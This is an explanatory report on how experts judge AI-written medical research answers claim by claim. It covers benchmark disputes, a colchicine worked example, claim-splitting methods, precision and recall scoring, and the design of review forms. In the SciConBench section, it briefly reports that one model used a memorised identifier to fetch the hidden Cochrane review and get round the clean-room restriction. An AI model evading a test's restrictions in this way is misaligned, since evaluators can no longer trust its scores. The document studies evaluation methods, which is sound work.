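# Expert Review of AI Answers in Medical Research: Claim-Level Checks, Time Limits and Coverage

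## What is claim-level expert review of medical answers?

Claim-level expert review measures how far readers can trust medical answers written by AI systems. Reviewers split each answer into claims, which are single statements that a reviewer can judge right or wrong without reading the rest of the answer. A doctor or scientist who knows the subject then judges them. Each claim gets its own verdict, instead of one mark for the whole answer, so anyone can see which claims were judged wrong.

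Medical research answers need claim-level review because they mix several kinds of statement. Suppose a researcher asks whether a drug prevents strokes and gets this answer: "The drug cut strokes by 20% in a trial of 4,000 patients. The benefit was largest in people over 75. Doctors should therefore offer it to older patients." The first statement may be correct, the second may come from a different trial, and the third may not follow from either. A reader who checks only the first will trust the whole answer too much.

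### The systems and the evidence they cite

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any passage plausibly, word by word. Without document search, the model writes everything, including its references, from what it learned in training, so some references may not exist. With document search (retrieval-augmented generation), software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes from them. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, describes how products for doctors use this technique to draw on guidelines, peer-reviewed research and expert summaries. OpenEvidence, a chatbot popular with US physicians, is one of these products. General models can also search the web, so search alone does not distinguish them from products for doctors.

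Search changes which errors an AI answer is likely to contain. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the cited papers back the statements attached to them. A claim is "supported" if a named source backs it, but a supported claim can still be false because the source may be wrong or out of date.

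Much of the cited evidence comes from two kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that later differences between the groups are likely to come from the treatment. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question and assess them together. Both usually report results with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate that shows how precise it is. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Suppose the 20% reduction in strokes had an interval running from a 45% reduction to a 15% increase. An answer that gave only the 20% figure would overstate the evidence, even though it copied the number correctly.

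### Exam questions with a key

The easiest way to test a language model's medical knowledge is with an exam that a computer can mark. MedQA, a common choice, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman et al., 2025) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care. Of those studies, 44.5% used licensing exam questions and only 5% used real patient data.

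A multiple-choice exam tests whether a model picks the right option, so it misses the errors a model makes when it has to compose an answer. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) compares the two formats for 23 models on questions about hospital discharge notes. On questions about the content of the notes, every model scored lower when it wrote freely than when it chose from a list, although the two sets of scores were strongly correlated (r = 0.948). Exams may therefore rank models reasonably well but overstate every model's ability, though part of the gap could come from the different marking schemes. Published exams are also prone to contamination, which means that their questions and answers can end up in the text developers use to train models.

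### Ratings of whole answers

An answer-level rating is a single score or preference that a reviewer gives to a whole answer. The completeness scale in *HealMed* (2026) is typical. A 5 means the answer contains all the essential medical information, a 3 means it is partly correct but omits something useful, and a 1 means it misses the central medical point or is mostly irrelevant. In other studies, reviewers see two answers side by side and choose the better one.

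Ratings of a whole answer capture overall qualities, such as whether it addresses the question and whether a doctor could act on it, but they don't show the reasons for the score. A reviewer who gives a 4 may have noticed a wrong dose or disliked the layout.

In the best-known recent example, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. They also used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of open-ended health conversations, and had AI models, not people, mark the conversations. On these items, GPT led with 88.0%, while the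 clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

The third test introduced human reviewers. It used 100 questions that NYU physicians had put to their hospital's internal version of GPT, and twelve US clinicians scored the answers without knowing which system had written them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that three of the twelve judged each answer on clinical correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The study covered six systems, including Google's AI search summaries, so three verdicts on each system's 100 answers make up the 1,800 annotations listed in CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. The general models won again, and OpenEvidence tied with the Google summaries.

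OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. The company argued that the general models had already seen the public test questions with their answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices. It said its tool lost 20% in one case for not using a particular email header. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the authors had sought access to its software to power an in-house medical AI and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Oermann replied that the team stands by the results and disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and institution require.

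The contamination objection is serious for the two public tests but does not apply to the 100 NYU questions, which were never public. The researchers added these questions only after peer reviewers had criticised the original design, as Kucharski confirmed in *Benchmark bickering* from the published review history. OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had not explained how they selected the NYU questions. UpToDate objected to the small sample and to the lack of "a rigorous clinical reference standard", meaning an agreed account of what a correct answer contains. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that holistic ranking favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. These last two points apply to almost any answer-level rating.

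### The opposite result, two weeks later

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In the resulting study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. This time OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8). Claude's figure was −1.5 points (−9.3 to 6.3). That interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with Claude winning as often as it lost.

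OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, while independent researchers analysed the data using a plan fixed in advance. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. Neither the company's involvement nor the low response rate proves bias, and OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account on its platform, though by a smaller margin. Commercial involvement is common in this field. For example, Kocaman and colleagues, who report that doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o, work for the company that built the small model.

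Feng and colleagues offer several explanations for the disagreement. NYU physicians had written their questions for a general chatbot, while the other set came from users of a specialised tool. The NYU reviewers scored each answer alone and are not known to have been matched to questions by specialty. Feng's team matched reviewers by specialty and showed them answers in pairs. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

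The second study also shows that a whole-answer rating can be only loosely tied to the facts in the answer. Accuracy ratings rose with answer length; every system had more wins than losses when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality, but the display hid the citations in that main analysis, so physicians could judge sources only from what the text mentioned. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which is enough time to read two answers and form a preference on five criteria, but hardly enough to open a cited trial.

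Agreement between physicians was also modest. Pairs agreed in 74% to 77% of cases, but any two ratings within one step of each other on a five-point scale counted as agreement. Two people choosing at random, with each option equally likely, would meet that standard 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.23 to 0.38 for four criteria and 0.09 for verifiability.

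Two blinded studies with practising physicians and real questions produced opposite winners. The ratings can't settle the disagreement because they record preferences, not errors. Feng and colleagues published their questions and answers, so others could still check them claim by claim. The NYU group released only its scoring guide and sample questions.

### Usual practice in health studies

Both panels were large by the standards of the field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025 in which people judged the output of language models. The panel had five or fewer members in 47 of these studies, including 22 where it had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the panel members were clinicians from a single specialty. All but one of the 71 studies tested some version of ChatGPT.

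Accuracy was the most common criterion, well ahead of relevance and completeness. Only 10 studies assessed whether credible evidence or references supported the answer, which is a notable gap for anyone interested in research questions. Reviewers mostly used five-point scales or scoring guides that the researchers had written for their own studies. Five studies did not define their criteria.

Yang and colleagues did not count how often studies report agreement between raters, but a narrower review did. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (Song, Makhdzir and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 studies of AI-written diabetes information. Ten reported a figure for agreement, and six fully hid the source of the text from raters. Of the 31 studies covered by *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 24 did not use blinding.

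When researchers report agreement between reviewers, it varies widely. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the accuracy of 900 answers about oral cancer guidelines. The surgeons in *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* barely agreed. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of advice for new mothers, suggests that one cause of low agreement is that raters cannot reliably tell answers apart on correctness or safety when most score near the top of the scale. If that is right, whole-answer scores will become less informative as models improve.

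### Verdicts on single claims

Judging claims separately preserves information that a single score loses. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies this approach to clinical answers with citations, using a language model to judge whether the sources support the claims. The procedure first identifies the factual claims, then checks whether each has a citation, whether the quoted words occur in the source, and whether those words fully support the claim. A claim can pass the first two checks and fail the third, in which case the reader knows which sentence to distrust.

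Experts can also judge units other than statements. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a safety test built on 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them. For this test, 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether medical actions would help or harm the patient. Palmer reports that, in the July 2026 version, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. Unlike a preference, each error corresponds to an action that someone can look up and dispute.

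NOHARM also shows the main weakness of claim-level review, which is that it can overlook what an answer leaves out. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). An answer can contain only true claims and still omit the one test the patient needs, and checking those claims won't reveal the omission. NOHARM could detect omissions because physicians had rated the plausible actions for each case, including those a model might fail to recommend. A claim-level review similarly needs a list of the facts that a good answer should include. Separate verdicts also don't show whether a conclusion drawn from true statements is fair, unless reviewers check the conclusion as a claim too.

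The quality of the verdicts also depends on how well someone has split the answer into claims (decomposition) and how many false claims the experts overlook.

### The price in expert time

Even reading the answers can exceed what experts have time for. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* puts the output of four models on 40 patient cases at 1,600 to 2,000 pages, on a subject that spans three specialties. Checking claims against sources takes longer than reading. The basic cost is simple to write down:

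expert hours = claims × reviewers per claim × minutes per claim ÷ 60

Suppose a team has 100 answers with 20 claims each. If two reviewers check every claim and each verdict takes five minutes, they will need about 333 hours in total. The 1,156 comparisons in Feng's study would total about 41 hours if each had taken the median time.

Because the total is fixed at 333 hours, spending more time on one part of the review leaves less for the rest. Ten minutes per claim would give reviewers time to open the cited trial, but the team would then have only enough hours for one reviewer per claim, with nobody to catch that person's mistakes. It could keep two reviewers at ten minutes each by checking half the claims, at the risk of missing a rare but dangerous error in the other half. Or it could have two reviewers check all 2,000 claims at five minutes each, in which case some verdicts would rest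 on memory instead of the source.

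## How is an answer split into claims an expert can judge?

The cost estimate above uses 20 claims per answer, but the number depends on the splitting method. Three methods applied to the same medical answers produced averages of about 4, 14 and 29 claims. The choice of method therefore changes how much expert time a review needs, and it can also change how accurate the answers appear. In recent studies, a language model usually splits the answers, and people check a sample of its output.

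### The colchicine example

Doctors have long used colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, to treat gout. Researchers have also tested it in people with heart disease because inflammation may contribute to heart attacks and strokes. Suppose someone asks, "Should patients take low-dose colchicine after a heart attack?" The answer below is a made-up example, but its trial figures are real.

> The COLCOT trial enrolled 4,745 patients who had had a heart attack in the previous 30 days. Researchers assigned them at random to 0.5 mg of colchicine once a day or a placebo. Over a median of 22.6 months, a major cardiovascular event occurred in 5.5% of the colchicine group and 7.1% of the placebo group. Diarrhoea was about as common on colchicine (9.7%) as on placebo (8.9%), and the drug also lowers deaths from cardiovascular causes. All patients should therefore take low-dose colchicine after a heart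 attack.

It splits into six claims:

1. The COLCOT trial enrolled 4,745 patients who had had a heart attack in the previous 30 days.
2. Researchers in COLCOT assigned patients at random to 0.5 mg of colchicine once a day or a placebo.
3. Over a median of 22.6 months in COLCOT, a major cardiovascular event occurred in 5.5% of the colchicine group and 7.1% of the placebo group.
4. In COLCOT, diarrhoea was about as common on colchicine (9.7%) as on placebo (8.9%).
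5. Low-dose colchicine lowers deaths from cardiovascular causes.
6. All patients should take low-dose colchicine after a heart attack.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 name the trial although the original sentences did not, because a reviewer may see each claim on its own.

Claims 1 to 4 match the trial report, *Efficacy and Safety of Low-Dose Colchicine after Myocardial Infarction* (2019). In claim 3, "major cardiovascular event" refers to the trial's main outcome, which combined cardiovascular death, resuscitated cardiac arrest, heart attack, stroke and urgent hospital treatment for angina that led to a procedure on the heart's arteries. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in two groups over time, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.96), meaning the rate was 23% lower on colchicine.

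Claim 5 is wrong. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death in COLCOT was 0.84, but the confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 1.52, so the data fit anything from a halving of deaths to an increase of about half. A Cochrane review, *Colchicine for the secondary prevention of cardiovascular events* (2025), pooled eight studies on this outcome and concluded that colchicine probably makes little or no difference.

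Claim 6 goes beyond the evidence. COLCOT excluded people with severe heart failure or severe kidney disease, so its results can't support advice to "all patients". The Cochrane review also recommends more research on limited use of the drug after a heart attack or similar emergency.

The answer is also at fault for omitting CLEAR SYNERGY, a later and larger trial that none of the six claims mentions. In *Colchicine in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, Jolly, d'Entremont and colleagues (2025) report assigning 7,062 patients to colchicine or placebo soon after a heart attack. Over a median of three years, 9.1% of the colchicine group and 9.3% of the placebo group had an event in the main outcome (hazard ratio 0.99, 0.85 to 1.16). The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, also titled *Colchicine in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2024), concludes that routine colchicine is not beneficial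 after a heart attack treated by opening the blocked artery.

That trial doesn't settle the question on its own. The Cochrane review of 12 studies with 22,983 participants found high-certainty evidence that colchicine reduces heart attacks and strokes in people with cardiovascular disease. A good answer would state that the evidence conflicts.

### How SciConBench produces claims

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a test that scores AI answers to medical research questions claim by claim. The questions come from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, whose reviews often inform clinical guidance. For each review, a language model rewrote the stated objectives as a question, and the review authors' conclusions became the reference answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and rated 92%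 faithful to the objectives. The test had 9,214 questions by October 2026, and the researchers add new reviews every month.

A six-step pipeline splits both the AI answer and the Cochrane conclusion into claims, which the researchers call atomic facts:

1. **Sentence splitting.** Software cuts the text into sentences, keeps bulleted lists together and drops chatter such as "Happy to help".
2. **Decomposition.** GPT-5.1 breaks each sentence into claims, with the whole paragraph and the question in view.
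3. **Restoring context.** GPT-5.1 replaces vague words such as "they" or "this method" with the names they stand for.
4. **Completing facts.** GPT-5-mini looks for claims that lack a condition or a comparison and rewrites them. "Works better" might become "works better than placebo".
5. **Relevance filter.** GPT-5-mini removes claims that neither answer the question nor give useful background. Its instructions use the nonsense label "Foo" in place of "relevant", so that the model applies the researchers' definition instead of its own idea of relevance. Cochrane conclusions skip this step.
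6. **Redundancy filter.** GPT-5-mini removes claims that repeat another claim from the same sentence.

Using the smaller model for the last three steps helped cut the cost per Cochrane conclusion from $0.35 to $0.13, which is very little compared with the cost of a doctor's time.

Two doctors then checked the 469 claims from 200 sentences. They rated 96.4% of the claims faithful to the source sentence and 96.0% complete, meaning that the claim expressed one full piece of information. In 98.0% of the sentences, the claims together captured the whole meaning, and in 90.5% no claim repeated another. Both doctors judged 20 of the sentences to test their agreement, and one doctor judged each of the other 180.

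These are good results, but small error rates add up over a long answer. If 3.6% of claims misstate the original and these errors occur at random, the reviewer of a 20-claim answer has about an even chance of judging at least one claim that the AI system never made.

Jung and colleagues describe two typical failures. In one, an answer reported that "some studies" of melatonin in breast cancer found less toxicity from chemotherapy, and the pipeline turned this into a broader association. In the other, an answer said that a modestly higher risk of lymphoma could not be ruled out in children taking a group of arthritis drugs. The claim kept that statement but left out the hazard ratio of 2.64 and its interval of 0.93 to 7.51, which a doctor would need to judge how worrying the risk is.

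The pipeline's instructions for restoring context forbid claims that refer to specific studies, which would also damage the colchicine example. The rule suits Cochrane conclusions, which sum up many trials, but it would remove "in COLCOT" from claim 4. The remaining claim, that diarrhoea is about as common on colchicine as on placebo, conflicts with CLEAR SYNERGY, where the rates were 10.2% on colchicine and 6.6% on placebo. Splitting would therefore make a correct claim doubtful. Anyone who reuses the pipeline for answers that discuss individual trials should change this rule.

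### Factual precision and recall

SciConBench sorts each claim in an AI answer into one of three groups: supported by the reference, contradicted by it, or neither. It then calculates two scores:

factual precision = (supported claims ÷ all claims) × (1 − contradicted claims ÷ all claims)

factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

For the colchicine answer, let the reference be the COLCOT report together with the Cochrane review. Claims 1 to 4 are supported, claim 5 on cardiovascular deaths is contradicted, and claim 6, the recommendation, is unsupported. The calculation is:

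factual precision = 4/6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.67 × 0.83 = 0.56

A contradicted claim lowers the score twice, because it reduces the share of supported claims and triggers the penalty in the second bracket. If claim 5 had been unsupported rather than contradicted, precision would have been 0.67.

Precision does not reveal the missing trial. Someone could delete claims 5 and 6, and precision would rise to a perfect 1.0 even though the answer still said nothing about CLEAR SYNERGY. Recall exposes the omission. A short list of reference facts for this question might have four entries:

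- COLCOT found fewer major cardiovascular events on colchicine than on placebo.
- CLEAR SYNERGY, a larger trial, found no such reduction.
- Pooled trials show fewer heart attacks and strokes.
- Pooled trials do not show fewer cardiovascular deaths.

The constructed answer covers only the COLCOT result, so its recall is 1/4. Adding one accurate sentence about CLEAR SYNERGY would double it.

Recall detects an omission only if the missing point is on the reference list. SciConBench takes its list from the conclusions of each Cochrane review, and the conclusions of the colchicine review don't mention any trial by name. So the answer would lose no marks for leaving out the CLEAR SYNERGY trial, though it would lose marks for other gaps, such as saying nothing about serious side effects.

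The choice of reference affects precision just as much. The abstract of the same review doesn't name COLCOT or give its figures, so if the abstract were the only reference, claims 1 to 4 would all count as unsupported and precision would fall to zero, even though all four are true.

### What SciConBench found

The researchers tested eight AI systems on 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. Each system could search the web, first freely and then in a "clean room" that hid the Cochrane review and anything published after it. Without this filter, a system can copy the review's conclusion instead of working it out from the studies. Filtering is hard to get right. When the researchers later tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it used a memorised identifier to fetch one review from a literature database, and they had to block that route.

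The researchers had a language model judge the claims, having compared it with doctors. The table gives the results. The overall score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low. The researchers calculated F1 for each question and then averaged the scores, so the average F1 can't be worked out from the averages in the other columns.

| System | Precision, clean room | Recall, clean room | F1, clean room | F1, free search |
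|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 reviews) | 0.357 | 0.243 | 0.237 | 0.351 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.384 | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.392 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
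| DR Tulu | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.145 | 0.175 |

Most of these systems are now old. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored an F1 of 0.411 in the clean room, and no model exceeded 0.49 on any of the three measures.

An unsupported claim may be true but absent from the reference, so the scores do not mean that most of the claims were false. The judging model saw only the abstract and plain-language summary of each review. When the researchers submitted Cochrane's own conclusions as the answer, the F1 was 0.95, but an independent expert who wrote a sound conclusion in different words and with different details would probably score lower. Contradictions are stronger evidence of error, and between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers, depending on the system and setting, had at least one claim that contradicted the review.

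Jung and colleagues also tested three products that the public or doctors use, all with free access to the web. OpenEvidence had an F1 of 0.522, Google AI Overview 0.384 and Google AI Mode 0.361. OpenEvidence covered about half of the reference facts, and 50.8% of its answers contradicted the review at least once. In the NYU study, clinicians had scored OpenEvidence level with Google's search summaries. The two studies used different questions, so they don't directly conflict, but the gap in F1 suggests that claim-level scoring can distinguish systems that look alike when reviewers rate whole answers.

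Splitting answers into claims also helped the researchers see how answers fail. The answers often reversed the effect of a treatment, misdescribed the quality of the evidence, or drew a broad conclusion where the review had separate findings for each outcome. The researchers read 20 logs closely. In 18 of them, the system made errors in combining the evidence, for example by overstating findings described in the sources as very uncertain. In six, it made errors in retrieving or choosing sources. Longer answers tended to have higher recall and lower precision, so a system could not raise its overall score just by writing more.

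### What goes wrong when medical text is split

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, popularized splitting a text into pieces and checking each one. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts and checks each against a knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. The original tests checked biographies against Wikipedia. Biographies are easy to split because a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" makes sense on its own.

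Medical answers are harder. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, listed the ways in which splitting them goes wrong:

- **Incomplete claims** lose a condition. "In adults with severe asthma, the drug reduces attacks" becomes "The drug reduces attacks", which may be false for everyone else.
- **Context-dependent claims** keep a vague reference, as in "Ice is good for this situation".
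- **Hallucinated claims** add something that the text never asserted. Hypotheticals often cause this. One doctor had written about what might happen if some tests were rare, and the splitting model produced the claim "The tests are rare".
- **Wrongly structured claims** are not statements at all. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is an instruction, and a reviewer can't easily match it to a sentence in a textbook.
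- **Unverifiable claims** concern the conversation itself, such as "I spoke with your doctor", or express sympathy.
- **Redundant claims** repeat another claim, so one error or one success counts twice.
- **Omitted claims** never make it out of the text, so nobody checks them.

To deal with these problems, the researchers wrote new instructions and eight medical examples for the splitting model, and named the method MedScore. They compared it with FActScore and with VeriScore, a later method that extracts only claims it classes as verifiable. They tested all three methods on 300 answers that doctors had posted on Reddit and a language model had expanded.

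| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Valid claims in a hand check of three answers | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |
| Claims judged true against medical texts | 45% | 63% | 65% |
| Claims judged true from GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |

The hand check is too small to give reliable percentages, but the last row shows a large difference. The apparent error rate ranged from 18% to 68%, even though the answers were the same in every column. Much of the difference came from malformed claims, which GPT-4o tended to mark as false. VeriScore's figure is high instead because it extracted few claims and the average leaves out answers from which it extracted none. It found nothing to check in more than half of the shorter answers from Yahoo.

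The number of claims also affects how long the review takes. With two reviewers and five minutes per verdict, checking an average answer would take 4.8 hours if FActScore split it and 2.3 hours if MedScore did. Based on the hand check, reviewers would spend most of the extra time on claims that nobody should be judging.

These answers were advice to patients. Answers to research questions contain less sympathy and fewer instructions, but more conditions, comparisons and measures of uncertainty, so losing a condition when splitting the answer is likely to be the greater danger.

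Other checks of splitting have found fewer problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 410 claims from non-medical answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. SciConBench's rate of unfaithful claims, 3.6%, is well above one in 410, perhaps because medical text is harder to split or because doctors are stricter judges than researchers checking their own method. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, found faults in the splitting of 11 of 120 passages. In five, the splitting slightly changed the meaning, and the rest mostly had incomplete splits or unresolved references. Correcting the faults changed the combined score by an average of 0.07 in the affected passages and 0.006 across all 120.

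The VetScore result is compatible with the large differences in the MedScore table. Fixing occasional mistakes in a method that suits the material barely changes the average, but choosing an unsuitable method can change the result completely. A team should therefore try its splitting method on a few of its own answers before any expert starts work, and publish the number of claims per answer alongside the scores.

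### How large a claim should be

Even when an answer is split without mistakes, someone has to decide how much to put into one claim. The unit could be a phrase, a full statement, a sentence or a whole section, and the choice changes the error rate even though the answer stays the same. For example, the four correct trial claims in the colchicine answer contain ten separate details: two about enrolment, three about treatment, three about events and follow-up, and two about diarrhoea. Adding the two faulty claims makes 12 phrases. The answer has five sentences, and the one on diarrhoea and deaths is half right and half wrong.

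| Unit | Units in the answer | Units with an error | Error rate | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 12 | 2 | 17% | 0.76 |
| Claim | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.56 |
| Sentence | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.48 |
| Whole section | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Large units can hide errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a language model checking a three-part claim may accept the whole claim because the evidence strongly supports two parts, and miss that it contradicts the third. Splitting the claim exposes the contradicted part, provided that one such part is enough to reject the whole. A hurried human reviewer could plausibly make the same mistake with the sentence on diarrhoea and deaths, since its first half is correct.

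Small units have the opposite problem. "5.5% of the colchicine group had an event" is true, but the reader can't judge whether the drug works without also seeing the 7.1% for placebo. Very small units also fill the total with easy facts, so a system could raise its precision by listing enrolment figures and doses while getting the main result wrong. *CREDENCE* also reports signs that splitting too finely adds noise to automatic checking.

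As a compromise, *TriQua* (2026) gives each extracted fact a simple core of subject, relation and object, and keeps any qualifiers attached to it. The core of claim 3 would be that colchicine reduced major cardiovascular events, and the qualifiers would be the trial, the comparison with placebo and the length of follow-up. The core and its qualifiers count as one item. This suits medical research well, because a finding about a treatment is rarely true or false without its population and comparison.

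A practical test is whether two parts of a statement could deserve different verdicts. If they could, as with diarrhoea and deaths, they should be separate claims. If one part means little without the other, as with the two event rates, they should stay together. Whole sections are still useful for judging whether a recommendation follows from the evidence before it, because the reviewer needs to see both.

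Error rates can be compared only between answers split in the same way. The number of errors per answer often changes less with the choice of unit. In the table, it stays at two whether the unit is a phrase, a claim or a sentence, while the error rate more than doubles.

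## What should the expert decide about each claim, and what should they be shown?

A reviewer who marks a claim "correct" may mean that the cited paper exists, that it backs the claim, that the claim is true, or that a reader could safely act on it. A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the review form allows only one verdict, nobody can tell later which test the reviewer applied.

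### Four questions about one claim

A review form can ask the four questions separately:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does the source back the claim?
3. Is the claim true on all the evidence?
4. Would acting on the claim cause harm?

Suppose the colchicine answer had cited the COLCOT report for its claim about diarrhoea and again for its closing recommendation.

| | "In COLCOT, diarrhoea was about as common on colchicine (9.7%) as on placebo (8.9%)" | "All patients should take low-dose colchicine after a heart attack" |
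|---|---|---|
| Source exists? | Yes | Yes |
| Source backs the claim? | Yes | No. The trial excluded people with severe heart failure or severe kidney disease |
| True on all the evidence? | Yes, as a statement about COLCOT | No. Trials conflict about the benefit, and "all patients" includes the excluded groups |
| Harm if acted on? | Probably mild. The larger CLEAR SYNERGY trial found more diarrhoea on colchicine, so the side effect may surprise a patient | Possibly serious for the excluded groups |

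These questions require different skills. Software can often confirm that a paper exists, and anyone trained to read trial reports can compare a claim with the report it cites. Judging whether a claim is true or could cause harm requires someone who knows the other trials and the patients.

In *ExpertQA* (2023), an early example of separate judgements, experts checked AI answers to questions they had written themselves. For each claim, they recorded whether the evidence supported it, whether every word was factually correct, whether the source was reliable, whether the claim was relevant and whether it needed a citation, but they did not record harm.

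Invented references are hard to spot by eye. They are often correctly formatted, with real researchers' names and plausible dates, according to *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool*, a study of answers about prostate cancer, researchers could not find 2 of the 30 references given by an early version of ChatGPT, even after extensive searches. For tools that search, such as OpenEvidence, expert time is better spent checking whether the source supports the claim.

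*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a pipeline called SourceCheckup to measure how often models cite working links and how often the cited sources support their statements. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on Mayo Clinic, UpToDate and a Reddit forum, and five models answered them. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and checked each statement against every source the answer cited. Models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not invent links, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers had at least one unsupported statement.

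These models are now old, but the scoring rules still matter. The scoring of individual statements was generous, since a statement counted as supported if any source in the answer backed it, even one cited for a different sentence. A whole answer failed if a single statement lacked support, which is harsh. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 36% of answers with 20 statements would pass.

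### Answers, sentences and evidence

*A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) shows how much verdicts at different levels can differ. Its dataset, MedAESQA, covers 40 popular questions that the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Thirty AI systems answered each question in 2024, using models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each verdict was the majority judgment of at least three clinicians.

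| What clinicians judged | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Answers the question at least partly, or does not | 1,108 of 1,200 acceptable |
| Each sentence | Required, borderline, unnecessary, inappropriate | 3,958 of 5,162 required |
| Each cited abstract | Supports, contradicts, neutral, not relevant | 5,489 of 8,111 supported the sentence |

Clinicians accepted 92% of the answers, yet about a third of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Two of the systems cited nothing, and clinicians accepted all 40 answers from each. Approving an answer is therefore no substitute for checking its sources.

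The figure for citations may be too low because the clinicians compared each sentence only with a paper's title and abstract. Some of the papers they labelled neutral may contain the evidence in the full text.

The sentence labels also combine two judgements. "Required", "borderline" and "unnecessary" describe relevance, while "inappropriate" means that following the sentence might harm the patient. None of the labels records whether the sentence is true given all the evidence, so a team that wants to know this has to ask the expert separately.

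### What each set of labels hides

SourceCheckup used only two labels, supported and not supported, so a claim that the source contradicts got the same label as one that the source never mentions. SciConBench separates contradictions, but its remaining group still mixes invented claims with true ones.

The labels in MedAESQA divide that remaining group by topic. A "neutral" paper is about the right subject but neither confirms nor refutes the sentence, and a "not relevant" paper is about something else. The distinction helps developers more than readers, because an irrelevant paper suggests that the search went wrong, while a neutral one suggests that the model wrote something its sources didn't support.

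Partial support causes more trouble, because how it is counted can decide the headline result. *Verifiable by Construction* used four labels for how well quotes back a claim: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. In the same set of answers from Claude Opus 5, exact quotes gave at least partial support to 97.7% of claims but full support to only 37.1%.

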